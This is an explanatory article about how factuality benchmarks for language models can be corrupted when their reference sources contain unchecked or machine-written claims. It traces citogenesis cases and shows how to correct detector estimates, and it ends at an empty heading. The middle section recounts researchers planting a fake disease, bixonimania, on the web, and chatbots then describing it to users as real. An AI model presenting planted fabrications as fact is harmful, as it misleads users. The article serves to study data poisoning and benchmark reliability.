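# Circular reporting and factuality benchmarks: when the reference sources contain model output

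## How factuality benchmarks decide what is true

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluent text that is sometimes false. A factuality benchmark is a test that scores how often a model's statements are true by comparing them with a reference, which the benchmark treats as true. The reference can be an encyclopedia, a single document, live search results, or an answer key, which is a stored list of correct answers. Developers publish factuality scores for new models, and other people use them to judge how much to trust the model.

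To score a model's answer, a person or a program compares it with a reference answer in the benchmark's key. Someone wrote that reference answer, and it can be wrong. Suppose a question asks what year the lighthouse at Port Ellery, an invented place, opened. The correct answer is 1887, but the key has 1878 because its writer took the date from an encyclopedia article with two digits swapped. A model that answers 1878 then gets the point, while one that correctly answers 1887 does not. The key error rate, written *e*, is the share of benchmark items whose reference answer is false.

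A misprint does limited harm, because few models would come up with 1878 by themselves. Now suppose a language model wrote the article's sentence and no editor looked at the harbour records. This is reference contamination, which means that a reference contains claims that came from a language model and that nobody checked against anything else. A newer model may also answer 1878 because it learned from the same article or from the older model's output, or because it guesses in the same way. That is a shared error, the same false answer given by two models or by a model and the reference, and the benchmark counts it as knowledge.

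Machine-written text, meaning text that a language model generated or substantially rewrote, can be true, so a benchmark builder can't find the false claims just by finding the machine-written ones. It would help to have the provenance of each claim or text, which is the record of who made it, when, from what, and how it has changed. Benchmarks differ a lot in how much provenance they keep. Designers have supplied the reference in four main ways, and each can let in model output by a different route.

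### A key that people wrote from web pages

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, consists of 4,326 short questions with one answer each. A typical one asks for the name of the woman whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe how the key came about:

1. A human annotator wrote a question and an answer, with a link to a web page that supported it. The answer had to be one that would not change over time, and people had to be able to answer the question as of December 31, 2023.
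2. The annotator looked at answers from four OpenAI models and went on only if at least one of them was wrong.
3. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer, and supplied one to three more links.
4. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the links led to at least two different website domains.

A grader (a ChatGPT model with instructions) compares the meaning of the model's answer with that of the stored one and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", without looking anything up. The main score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that answers only 19% of all questions correctly scores about 30% if 80% of its attempts are correct.

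Wikipedia was one of the sources for about 3,500 of the questions. The next most common site, the fan encyclopedia Fandom, served 410. The rule about two domains guards against a slip on one site, but it does not secure independent sources, that is, sources that did not get the claim from one another or from a common earlier source. A news site and a fan wiki that both copied Wikipedia would satisfy it. (Wei and colleagues put the benchmark's error rate at around 3%.)

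The cutoff at the end of 2023 applies to the facts but not to the pages that annotators consulted. The Comries married in 1985, but somebody could have rewritten the page about their marriage in 2024, a week before an annotator opened it, possibly using ChatGPT, which had been public for over a year. Once the annotators finished, later changes to the pages could not affect the stored answer key unless somebody revised it.

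In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They removed questions that shared a source page, near-duplicates (119 questions asked about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities) and questions whose source sites restrict the use of their pages by AI developers. They also repaired links that didn't lead to a useful source, including one that led to an NFT. Finally, they graded numerical answers less strictly. The old grader had failed a model for answering that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, because the answer key had 2,111,578. The new key gives an acceptable range.

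Reconciling conflicting sources is the step that matters most here. Haas and colleagues compared the stored answers with the original links and with the answers of several models that could search the web. When the sources supported more than one answer, the researchers corrected the key if they could and otherwise dropped the question. For numbers, a model that could run code checked whether every source was within 5% of the stored answer, and those sources included a "search augmented LLM" as well as web pages. This step reduced the set from 1,218 questions to 1,073. It probably removed many more errors than it introduced. But a false answer is most likely to survive such a filter when the key, the web and the models all give it, so the remaining errors will tend to be the kind that reference contamination produces. The filter also checked a key from 2024 against the web of 2025.

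Haas and colleagues report that models with web tools score almost perfectly on the new set, and they recommend it only for testing what a model knows from memory. A near-perfect score with search is good evidence that the answer key matches what a search engine returns, but it doesn't show that the matching answers are true.

### A saved copy of Wikipedia

A short key is no use for marking a long answer with forty claims in it. FActScore, from 2023, was an early and influential way around this. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, ask a model for a person's biography and split the text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information. They then count how many of these a chosen knowledge source supports. The score of a single response is a plain share:

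$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of atomic facts that the source supports}}{\text{number of atomic facts in the response}}.$$

A biography with 30 atomic facts, 21 of them supported, scores 0.7. A model's FActScore is its average score over all the prompts it answers. In the automatic version, one model splits the biography into atomic facts, a retrieval program fetches five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and another model uses them to label each fact "True" or "False".

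The source is a snapshot of English Wikipedia, a copy saved on April 1, 2023 and not changed since. ChatGPT had been released only four months earlier, so there had been little time for machine-written text to enter Wikipedia, and none was added to the copy later. Of the four kinds of reference, a snapshot has the clearest date.

Min and colleagues state that their score measures whether a given source supports a fact, not whether the fact is "globally true or false". They also assume that passages in the source do not conflict. They checked 30 facts about little-known people that ChatGPT had stated and Wikipedia did not support, and found support for 3 of them elsewhere on the web. One was the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which her Wikipedia page left out. A model can therefore be marked down for a true statement because Wikipedia omits it.

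In the opposite case, PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine, wrote that a film had won the producer Sajid Nadiadwala "various" awards for a debut director. Wikipedia had nearly the same sentence, which was false because a table on the page listed one award and the news article cited for the sentence did not support the plural. The annotators rejected the claim, but without the table they would have had good reason to accept it.

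Human-written biographies scored well above those of every model in the paper, but this comparison is suspect. Min and colleagues obtained the human-written biographies through DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, so the human baseline largely compares Wikipedia with itself.

### A live search by a checking model

A saved copy of Wikipedia goes out of date and lacks many true facts. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, uses a search engine instead. Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that call for long answers on 38 topics. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a language model splits the response into individual facts, writes search queries for each one, reads the results, and judges whether they support or refute the fact.

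The usual score for this kind of test also rewards completeness. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives the definition. Let $n$ be the number of facts in the response, $S$ the number with support, and $K$ the number of supported facts that earns full marks for coverage. Then

$$Pr = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 \cdot Pr \cdot R_K}{Pr + R_K}.$$

A response with 40 facts, 32 of them supported, has a precision of 0.8. If $K$ is 64, its recall is 0.5 and its score is about 0.62. Suppose four of the eight unsupported facts are false, and websites later publish machine-written articles that repeat them. On a second check, the same response has 36 supported facts and scores 0.69.

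Nothing in the method prevents this. *FactCorrector* defines a fact as supported if at least one passage in the source clearly supports it. A single page is enough, and it could be one made from the tested model's own earlier output. The reference is whatever the search returns at that moment, so nobody can later reconstruct what the checker used unless the operator saves the results. Of the four designs, this one is the most exposed to later machine-written text, but it is also the only one that can grade an answer about last week's events.

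Some newer checkers save money by searching less. *ElementCheck* describes one, FaStFact, that settles some claims before any search by using a language model's confidence, so the model itself is the reference for those claims.

Web search has become the usual way to check claims. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) says that most work on long answers splits them into claims, searches for evidence and verifies each claim, and it lists reliance on "noisy web search" as one of the method's weaknesses. VeriScore, a successor to SAFE, also uses Google Search, which *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) treats as an advantage over Wikipedia because it covers more topics. *EAVer* (September 2026) trains a single model to group claims, search, reuse evidence it has already found, and judge each claim. This is more efficient, but one bad page can then support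 several claims.

*IUQ* (2026) uses LongFact without the search. For "consistency and reproducibility", it selects 50 prompts whose subjects have their own Wikipedia entries and checks the answers against those articles. This makes the check much more reproducible if the articles come from a dated copy. If the checker fetches the current version of an article, the reference still changes between runs, though more slowly than a search engine's results.

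### A document handed to the model

The fourth way is to give the model the reference along with the question. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FACTS Grounding, a benchmark for which human raters took web documents on subjects such as finance, medicine and law, and wrote 1,719 requests about them. The model gets the document, the request, and an instruction to use only the document. Several judge models then evaluate the response. A judge fails the whole response if it finds a single informative claim with no basis in the document, and the score is the average over the judges. A separate check disqualifies evasive responses, such as one that explains a fall in revenue by saying that the company "faced challenges".

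The documents date from January 2025 or earlier and have not changed since. Any of them could already have been machine-written when a rater picked it. The quality checks that Jacovi and colleagues describe cover the requests and the legibility of the text, but not whether a document is correct.

The benchmark measures faithfulness, which is whether a statement agrees with a document that somebody supplied or cited. The model must keep to the document even where it conflicts with what the model learned in training. If a leaflet dates the Port Ellery lighthouse to 1878, the answer 1878 passes and 1887 fails, even if 1887 is correct. Faithfulness is worth measuring because someone who wants a contract summarised wants its terms, not the model's opinion of them. A false document doesn't invalidate a faithfulness score, but a high score doesn't show that the model's statements are true.

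Comparing a claim with the page that a model cites for it also tests only whether the page supports the claim, which doesn't establish that the claim is true. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split the generated summaries at the top of Google's results into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. About 4% of all claims conflicted with the page, and for 7% the text they could retrieve did not address the point. The other 89% were faithful to their pages, but how many of those were true depends on whether the pages were accurate. Xu and colleagues also found that source quality and faithfulness were largely independent, so better pages did not reliably bring more faithful summaries.

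### What to do with unclear evidence

Every factuality benchmark needs a rule for claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts. FActScore counts a claim against the model if the reference doesn't address it. For *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on politics and current events from the company Forum AI, fact-checkers looked up each claim in outside sources, taking into account the date of the response. They marked a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and marked all others "true", including ambiguous claims and claims on which informed people disagree.

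Even with this generous rule, the experts often differed. On a held-out set, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Wilde and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to how strictly the experts applied the standard, for example whether the evidence justified the word "most" in a claim about what most states say. An AI judge built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, with access to web search, then applies the standard at scale, more strictly than the experts. Senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these, the judge was right or the claim was genuinely ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

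So some claims that NewsBench labels "true" are merely unrefuted. The published pass rates, from 57.1% for Grok 4.3 to 91.1% for GPT-5.5, are the share of responses in which the judge flagged nothing as false, so a response can pass even if not everything in it is true.

The rule also affects how much machine-written text is needed to change a score. Under FActScore's rule, a false claim gains a point only if supporting text gets into the reference. Under the NewsBench rule, a new fabrication may pass without any support because nobody has contradicted it yet. If a contradiction exists, a few pages repeating the false claim may be enough to make a clear case disputed.

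### Benchmarks that developers report in 2026

Newer tests have replaced most of the designs from 2023 and 2024, but their references have lasted longer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of what Anthropic published about its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, says the company reported three tests of factual knowledge: an internal set of difficult human-written questions called 100Q-Hard, SimpleQA Verified, and AA-Omniscience. The model took all three without web search, and the main score was correct answers minus incorrect ones, which penalizes guessing. A 2026 model thus still gets marks for matching answers that annotators took mostly from Wikipedia as it stood in 2024 or earlier. Haas and colleagues found that many links in SimpleQA Verified lead to established encyclopedias, and took this as a sign that the sources are credible and varied. They probably are credible,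 but an answer key that relies on encyclopedias also inherits whatever those encyclopedias have in common.

Google's FACTS Leaderboard dates from December 2025 and remains open to new models. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, combine four tests in it: FACTS Grounding with newer judges, questions about images, questions for a model with a search tool, and FACTS Parametric, 2,104 questions that a model must answer from memory. (The newer judges are still rough instruments. On 320 responses that people had also rated, they scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to passing and failing verdicts.)

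Every answer in FACTS Parametric must be supported by Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues chose Wikipedia because practically all models train on it, so the test measures how well a model recalls its training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers using a search tool. The team kept a question if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported Gemini's answer and five other models, without search, all failed to give that answer. Three human annotators then checked each question. They could see Gemini's answer and a link, whereas SimpleQA's second annotator had to find the answer independently.

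With this order of work, if Gemini's draft answer was false, a model that gave the true answer was marked wrong, which made the question look hard and helped to keep it in the test. The annotators were then the main safeguard against Gemini's mistake entering the answer key. They were told to search beyond the given link and to reject an answer that reliable sources disputed, which is a decent safeguard against errors that the web contradicts but does very little about errors that the web repeats. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the first two places in the original results for this test. Ability may entirely explain that, but the ranking alone does not separate ability from shared error.

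### Leakage, collapse and contamination

People who build benchmarks already worry about "contamination", but they nearly always mean test leakage, where a model's training data contains benchmark questions or answers, rather than model output in the reference sources. The model then recites the answer from memory. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) cites a case in which a fairly small model reached the level of GPT-4 by learning leaked test questions that had been reworded, which the standard filters did not catch.

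In model collapse, models degrade because they train on the output of other models. Scores on a benchmark with a sound reference would then fall. If the reference is contaminated, the benchmark itself is faulty, and scores can rise while the model gets no better or even gets worse. In the lighthouse example, a model with leaked answers gives 1878 because the answer key was in its training data, while a collapsed model may no longer retain any information about the lighthouse. Under reference contamination, the key itself contains 1878 because a model once fabricated that date.

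The three can occur together. The same machine-written page may be in a new model's training data and also serve as the reference for marking that model. But they need different remedies, and a remedy for leakage may leave the reference no better or even make it worse. The FACTS benchmarks keep about half of their questions private, which is a good defence against leakage but doesn't make the answer key correct. Another common defence is to write questions from very recent texts that no model has trained on yet. Those texts date from years when anyone could publish model output at almost no cost, so using them raises the risk of reference contamination.

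The worst cases come from circular reporting, which is older than language models. In circular reporting, one source looks like several because others repeat it, whether or not they say so. Anyone who counts the repetitions will mistake them for independent confirmation.

Citogenesis is circular reporting that passes through an encyclopedia. Another website repeats an unsourced claim from an encyclopedia article, and an editor then cites that website as the claim's source. The cartoonist Randall Munroe coined the word in 2011, when people still did the copying themselves. After one such loop, two website domains support the claim, which is all that SimpleQA's rule required.

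## Documented cases of claims that came to confirm themselves

Randall Munroe coined the term "citogenesis", a pun on "cytogenesis" (the formation of cells), in *Citogenesis*, a November 2011 strip of his web comic xkcd. In his loop, once Wikipedia cites a source that copied an invented fact from it, other writers see what looks like a proper source and repeat the fact too. In the comic's hover text, Munroe says he had just read a popular science book by a respected author, and that much of its thesis was based on wildly inaccurate data that traced back to Wikipedia. He doesn't name the book, so that people will stay alert.

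Everyone in the loop except the person who invents the claim is acting fairly normally. Circular reporting had already done far more damage elsewhere, as with the prewar intelligence on Iraq that came from the informant Curveball or concerned uranium from Niger. But Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so anyone can date the steps by which a claim came to confirm itself.

### Two claims that people typed into Wikipedia

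In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a raccoon relative from the Americas, to say that the animal was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". It was a private joke, because he and his brother had seen coatis at the Iguaçu Falls in Brazil and mistaken them for aardvarks, which live in Africa and are not related. He gave no source, and the phrase did not exist online before his edit. When he searched for it about a year later, hundreds of websites about coatis were using it.

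On June 21, 2010, four British newspapers (the Independent, the Daily Express, the Metro and the Daily Telegraph) mentioned Brazilian aardvarks in stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain. The Express and the Metro both reported ten of them in Cumbria, so the stories probably came from a single press release or agency report. A Wikipedia editor later cited a newspaper article as a source for the name. By then the name seemed to have the support of an encyclopedia, several national newspapers and hundreds of websites, but all of them depended on Breves.

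The name then appeared in books from the University of Chicago Press and Cambridge University Press. In the Cambridge book, from 2014, the historian Neil Safier uses the name, itself a copied error, in a sentence about the naturalist Buffon's complaint that practically everyone after Marcgrave had copied Marcgrave's mistake about the number of toes on the animal's hind feet.

Eric Randall exposed the joke in the New Yorker in May 2014, and editors removed the name, which had been in the article for almost six years.

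Claims about names are hard to correct, because "also known as" becomes true if enough people use the name. In 2007 an editor added to the article on rabbits that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of them a "fluffle". Somebody removed the statement in 2010, but it was back in 2015 with a source dated 2011. By then authors were using the word in books. In 2023 the linguist Ben Zimmer traced it to the 2007 edit. "Fluffle" is arguably a real word for a group of rabbits now, but the claim about northern Canada has no more support than it had in 2007. Questions about names like this are better left out of benchmarks.

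Casio introduced the F-91W, a cheap digital watch, in June 1989. In 2009 someone gave the release year as 1991 in the watch's Wikipedia article, and in 2011 a BBC article repeated the error. People who contacted primary sources were told 1989 every time, but the wrong year was hard to remove because the BBC is usually a reliable secondary source. In 2019 the American television station KSNV reported on the mistake as an example of citogenesis, and editors then restored 1989, citing KSNV.

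The primary evidence had always pointed to 1989. In 2019 a news organisation published that evidence, and editors could then set one news report against another.

The watch is the more worrying of these two cases for someone building a benchmark, because "In what year did Casio release the F-91W?" is the kind of question SimpleQA's annotators wrote. An annotator who wrote it in 2018 would have found 1991 on two separate websites. A second annotator, working independently, would probably have found the same two pages and agreed. The question would have passed every check, and any model that gave the correct year, 1989, would have been marked wrong.

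In all these cases, the source is newer than the sentence it supports. The coati sentence dates from 2008 and the newspaper stories from 2010. For the watch the years are 2009 and 2011, and for the fluffle 2007 and 2011. The same thing happened in 2014, when someone added to the British comedian Dave Gorman's Wikipedia article that he had taken a career break to hitchhike around the Pacific Rim. When the statement was questioned, an editor cited a newspaper article published after the statement was added. Gorman denied the story on television two years later.

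A benchmark builder can check for circular reporting by comparing the date a sentence entered an article with the date of its cited source. A source newer than the sentence doesn't prove circularity by itself, since editors often find good sources for true statements later, but it is a reason to look for an older one.

### A scanning error that language models learned

About two dozen scientific papers contain the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". The phrase is nonsense, though it resembles the name of a standard laboratory technique, scanning electron microscopy.

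Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace "vegetative electron microscopy" to two articles from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software used to digitise them read across the gap between two columns and joined "vegetative" to "electron". In 2017 and 2019, two papers by Iranian scientists used the phrase in their English captions and abstracts. The cause there seems to have been a separate error in translation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

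To find out which language models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original articles to continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently wrote "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which were still in wide use when the researchers published. The researchers compared what developers had disclosed about their training data and concluded that the phrase most likely first entered it through Common Crawl, a huge collection of scraped web pages.

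People noticed the phrase because it sounds wrong to anyone who knows microscopes. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist spotted it in a 2022 paper and commented that November on PubPeer, a forum for criticism of published research. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for fraudulent papers, then searched Google Scholar and found more examples, most of them by authors from Iran. He also suggested that the phrase came from the misread columns.

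Publishers responded inconsistently. Springer Nature retracted the chemist's paper in 2024, and MDPI corrected another to read "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended the wording in a third. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the editor-in-chief had confirmed the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction. Its defence is the closest this case comes to the step where a citation comes back, because a respected publisher supplied a meaning for a meaningless phrase and so gave the next author a reason to use it. In April 2025 Google Scholar still listed 22 papers with the phrase.

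There is good evidence that models learned the phrase, but much weaker evidence that they put it into the literature. Snoswell and colleagues prompted the models with text from the articles in which a bad scan had joined the words. This shows that the models had absorbed the scanning error, but not that a model would use the phrase unprompted while helping someone write about cellulose from date syrup.

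The phrase became more common in the 2020s, as it would if authors were writing with models, but paper mills could also have spread it. These businesses produce fake research for sale and reuse their own text, so one bad sentence can spread through many papers with no model involved. The retracted paper matched an advertisement in Farsi, posted on the messaging service Telegram, that offered places on the paper's list of authors. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, too late to have written the retracted paper, but GPT-3 could have written it. Magazinov guesses that a model produced the phrase and a network of fraudsters then copied it from paper to paper.

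The Problematic Paper Screener, an automated tool, now searches 130 million articles for the phrase every week. It can only catch errors that somebody has already noticed. Filtering a model's training data to remove every page with the phrase would be no better because, as Snoswell and colleagues point out, it would also remove the pages that explain the mistake.

### A disease that researchers invented as a test

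Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, had been teaching students where language models get their data and found that few of them understood it. With her team she invented a condition called bixonimania, a discolouration around the eyes that blue light from screens supposedly causes, and planted it on the web to see where it would go. The chain ran as follows:

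- **March to May 2024.** The team published two posts on the blogging site Medium, the first in mid-March. It then put two papers on a preprint server, where authors can post research without peer review, on April 26 and May 6.
- **April 2024.** Chatbots began to describe bixonimania as real.
- **November 27, 2024.** A paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* cited the second preprint.
- **March 30, 2026.** *Cureus* retracted that paper after the journal *Nature* had asked about it.
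- **April 7, 2026.** *Nature* published Chris Stokel-Walker's report on the experiment.
- **April 10, 2026.** The preprint server withdrew the second preprint for "fabricated and non-authentic content".

The team had made the hoax easy to spot. *Bixonimania* (2024), the second preprint, lists three authors who don't exist, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, and the first author's name translates as "lying loser". The paper reports recruiting "fifty made-up individuals". The "blue" light in its trial has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red. It sorts skin into types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI, and it thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for "its work in advanced trickery". Its reference list includes two articles dated 2023 with "bixonimania" in the title, although the team only began to circulate the word in 2024. A reader who looked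 only at the reference list would have thought the field was established.

*Nature* collected the chatbots' answers, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several of them. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some answers came from questions that used the word "bixonimania". These are weaker evidence, because chatbots often treat a false name in the question as real. Others came from questions that only described discoloured eyelids and blue light, so the chatbot must have introduced the disease itself.

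Training and releasing a model takes months, so a chatbot that described bixonimania in April 2024 had almost certainly retrieved it through a web search. The first preprint went up on April 26, so most of that month's answers can only have been based on the blog posts. A factuality checker that relies on live search, as SAFE does, would have retrieved the same pages.

*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published in *Cureus*, studied 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in northern India. The paper otherwise looks like ordinary research, but its discussion calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the complaint, linked to blue light, and cites the second preprint. The fake authors had written that further research into the mechanism was "warranted", which the *Cureus* paper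 changed to "underway".

Nobody has shown that a chatbot told them about bixonimania. They had found that patients with darker circles spent more time in front of screens, so they had good reason to search for work on blue light, and an ordinary search could have led them to the preprint. The planted source is known to have reached both chatbots and a journal, but no one has shown a link between the two.

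Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* quotes the retraction notice, which mentions "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". Tangermann also reports that when *Nature* asked ChatGPT about bixonimania in 2026, it answered that the condition was probably made up, but a few days later it answered that the condition was real. Several chatbots gave corrected answers after *Nature* published its report.

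The claim remained in a peer-reviewed paper for 16 months, and the retraction does not change copies that people made during that time. The fixed set of documents in FACTS Grounding, for example, could include such a copy, though there is no sign that it does. If it did, a response that called bixonimania an emerging form of dark circles would still pass.

People planted bixonimania on purpose, so the case shows the route a false claim can take, but not how often a model starts one down it. The case may also make that route look easier than it usually is, because a search for a newly invented word returns only the pages its inventors wrote, while a false statement about measles would appear among thousands of true ones. This concern applies less to the questions about eyelids, where the fake disease came up even though real dermatology pages were available.

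### An encyclopedia that a model writes

Elon Musk's company xAI opened Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia of AI-generated articles, on October 27, 2025. The next day it had 885,279 articles, while the English Wikipedia had over 7 million, and many Grokipedia articles cite Wikipedia at the end (Fortune, 2025). Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here* describes much of the content as adapted from Wikipedia, with a framing that often favours Musk's politics. Human editors do not debate the text as they do on Wikipedia.

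A few months later, the Guardian asked GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, more than a dozen questions, and the model cited Grokipedia nine times. The subjects included the Iranian government's ties to the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell and the British historian Richard Evans, according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*. Gizmodo asked ChatGPT similar questions, and it also cited Grokipedia. Some users reported the same of Anthropic's Claude, though only in social media posts. OpenAI replied that its model aims to draw on a broad range of public sources and that ChatGPT clearly shows which ones it used.

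The test was small and journalists chose the questions, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT cites Grokipedia in ordinary use. A statement that cites Grokipedia also isn't necessarily false. The more useful result is that ChatGPT cited Grokipedia only on more obscure topics, not on those for which the site was already notorious. This may be because the search tool had plenty of better pages for the famous topics. But many factuality benchmark questions are also about obscure topics, because the builders of SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric kept only questions that some or all of the models they tried got wrong.

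Few people seem to read Grokipedia directly. Gizmodo cites estimates from the data company Similarweb that the site's US traffic fell from a peak of 460,000 visits on October 28 to about 30,000 a day within weeks. But a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can still repeat the site's contents, so a model-written site's visitor count is a poor guide to how far its claims will spread.

Grokipedia further weakens SimpleQA's two-domain rule, because a Grokipedia article adapted from Wikipedia counts as a second source. If Grokipedia had existed in 2018, it could have supplied a third domain for the Casio's wrong year. The adapted article might well have kept the error after Wikipedia's editors corrected it.

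### The five cases compared

| Case | Who invented the claim | What models did | Did it reach a reference source? | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Brazilian aardvark" | A student, as a joke | Nothing | Yes: Wikipedia, then two books from university presses | July 2008 to May 2014 | An article in the New Yorker |
| Casio F-91W, "1991" | A Wikipedia editor | Nothing | Yes: Wikipedia, with the BBC in support | 2009 to 2019 | Primary sources, then a television station's report |
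| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | Scanning software and, separately, a slip in translation | Repeated it | Yes: about two dozen papers | 2017 to at least April 2025 | A chemist who noticed the odd wording |
| Bixonimania | Researchers, as a test | Repeated it | Yes: at least one peer-reviewed paper | March 2024 to April 2026 | *Nature*'s report on the experiment |
| Grokipedia | No single claim: a model generates the articles | Wrote the articles; other companies' models cited them | It is itself a reference source | Online since October 2025 | Test questions from journalists |

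Only the first two cases are citogenesis in the strict sense. In the next two, the claim spread from a bad source, and a model was among those that repeated it. Comparing dates would not have caught bixonimania, because the preprint is older than the paper that cites it.

No model invented the claim in any of the first four cases. Grokipedia's model could well have invented some of what it wrote, but the press reports are about which sources ChatGPT cited, and they don't trace any invented claim from its first appearance to its reappearance. Nobody appears to have published a case of a model's invented claim ending up in a benchmark's answer key.

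That is only somewhat reassuring, because three of the five cases involve a phrase that nobody had used before. Anyone can search for "Brazilian aardvark" and find its first appearance, but searching for "1991" won't show where a wrong date came from. Answer keys consist largely of dates, names and numbers, and the one such case here took ten years to correct, even though Casio knew the answer. Routine checking did not expose any of the errors. Peer reviewers passed the nonsense phrase many times and the fake disease at least once.

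To document that an answer key contains a claim a model made up, someone would have to find a false answer, identify the page it came from, and show that a model wrote the claim on that page without a source. Most benchmarks publish at most a link to the page. The page may have changed since the annotator read it, and few websites record whether a person or a model wrote their text.

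## Estimating how much machine-written text a reference source holds

Proving that a model wrote a particular page is hard, but estimating how many pages in a large collection are machine-written is much easier. The usual tool is a detector, a program that flags text that looks machine-written. Detectors miss some machine-written pages and flag some human-written ones, so the share of pages they flag can differ from the share that models wrote. Researchers can correct for this if they know how often the detector makes each kind of error.

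### Correcting a detector's flag rate

A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that it flags. Its specificity is the share of human-written texts that it correctly leaves alone, so 1 minus the specificity is its false-alarm rate. The flagged texts are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

$$\text{flag rate} = \text{true share} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true share}) \times (1 - \text{specificity}).$$

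Solving for the true share gives

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flag rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 8% of an encyclopedia's articles, the true share of machine-written articles is 0.06 / 0.88, or about 6.8%. If it flags 3%, the true share is only 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. In the second case, the detector flags 300 of 10,000 articles, but only about 102 of those are machine-written, and the other 198 are false alarms. A benchmark builder who removed every flagged article would lose about two human-written articles for each machine-written one.

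When the true share of machine-written text is low, the estimate depends mostly on the detector's specificity. If 3% of the text is flagged, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 give an estimate of 1.1%. Raising the specificity to 0.99 roughly doubles the estimate to 2.2%, and lowering it to 0.97 reduces the estimate to zero. Lowering the sensitivity to 0.70 while keeping the specificity at 0.98 only raises the estimate to 1.5%.

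### Measuring false alarms on old text

Researchers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on a source by running it on that source's pages from before 2022. The web had very little machine-written text then, so practically every page the detector flags is a false alarm.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found evidence that a detector can wrongly flag a larger share of web pages than of the texts used to calibrate it. Their main detector was an open version of Pangram, a commercial product, set to flag 1% of the human-written texts in a standard test collection. It flagged 4.5% of English web pages saved from 2019 to 2021, and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. As a check, they ran 20,100 of the old pages through Pangram's commercial version, which flagged two. Neither was among the 1,593 that the open version had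 flagged, so the open version's flags were almost certainly mistakes. These mistakes clustered on particular websites, perhaps because page templates triggered the detector.

Suppose this detector catches 72.5% of machine-written pages and flags 37% of a set of mixed-language pages. With the 1% false-alarm rate from the test collection, the formula estimates that 50% of the pages are machine-written. With the 28.5% rate measured on old pages, the estimate is 19%.

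To measure sensitivity, researchers need texts that they know a model wrote, so old text doesn't help. Most collections of model-written text come from models that are now years old. A detector also scores misleadingly well on texts like those it was trained on. When Visokay and colleagues left such texts out, their main detector's measured sensitivity on English fell from 0.899 to 0.725. Keeping them would have made their estimate of the machine-written share about 20% too low. Some people now also run model output through "humanizers", programs that disguise it. Wiki Education, a non-profit that teaches students to edit Wikipedia, admits in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) that it has no good way of telling how much machine-written text its detector misses.

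### Counting words

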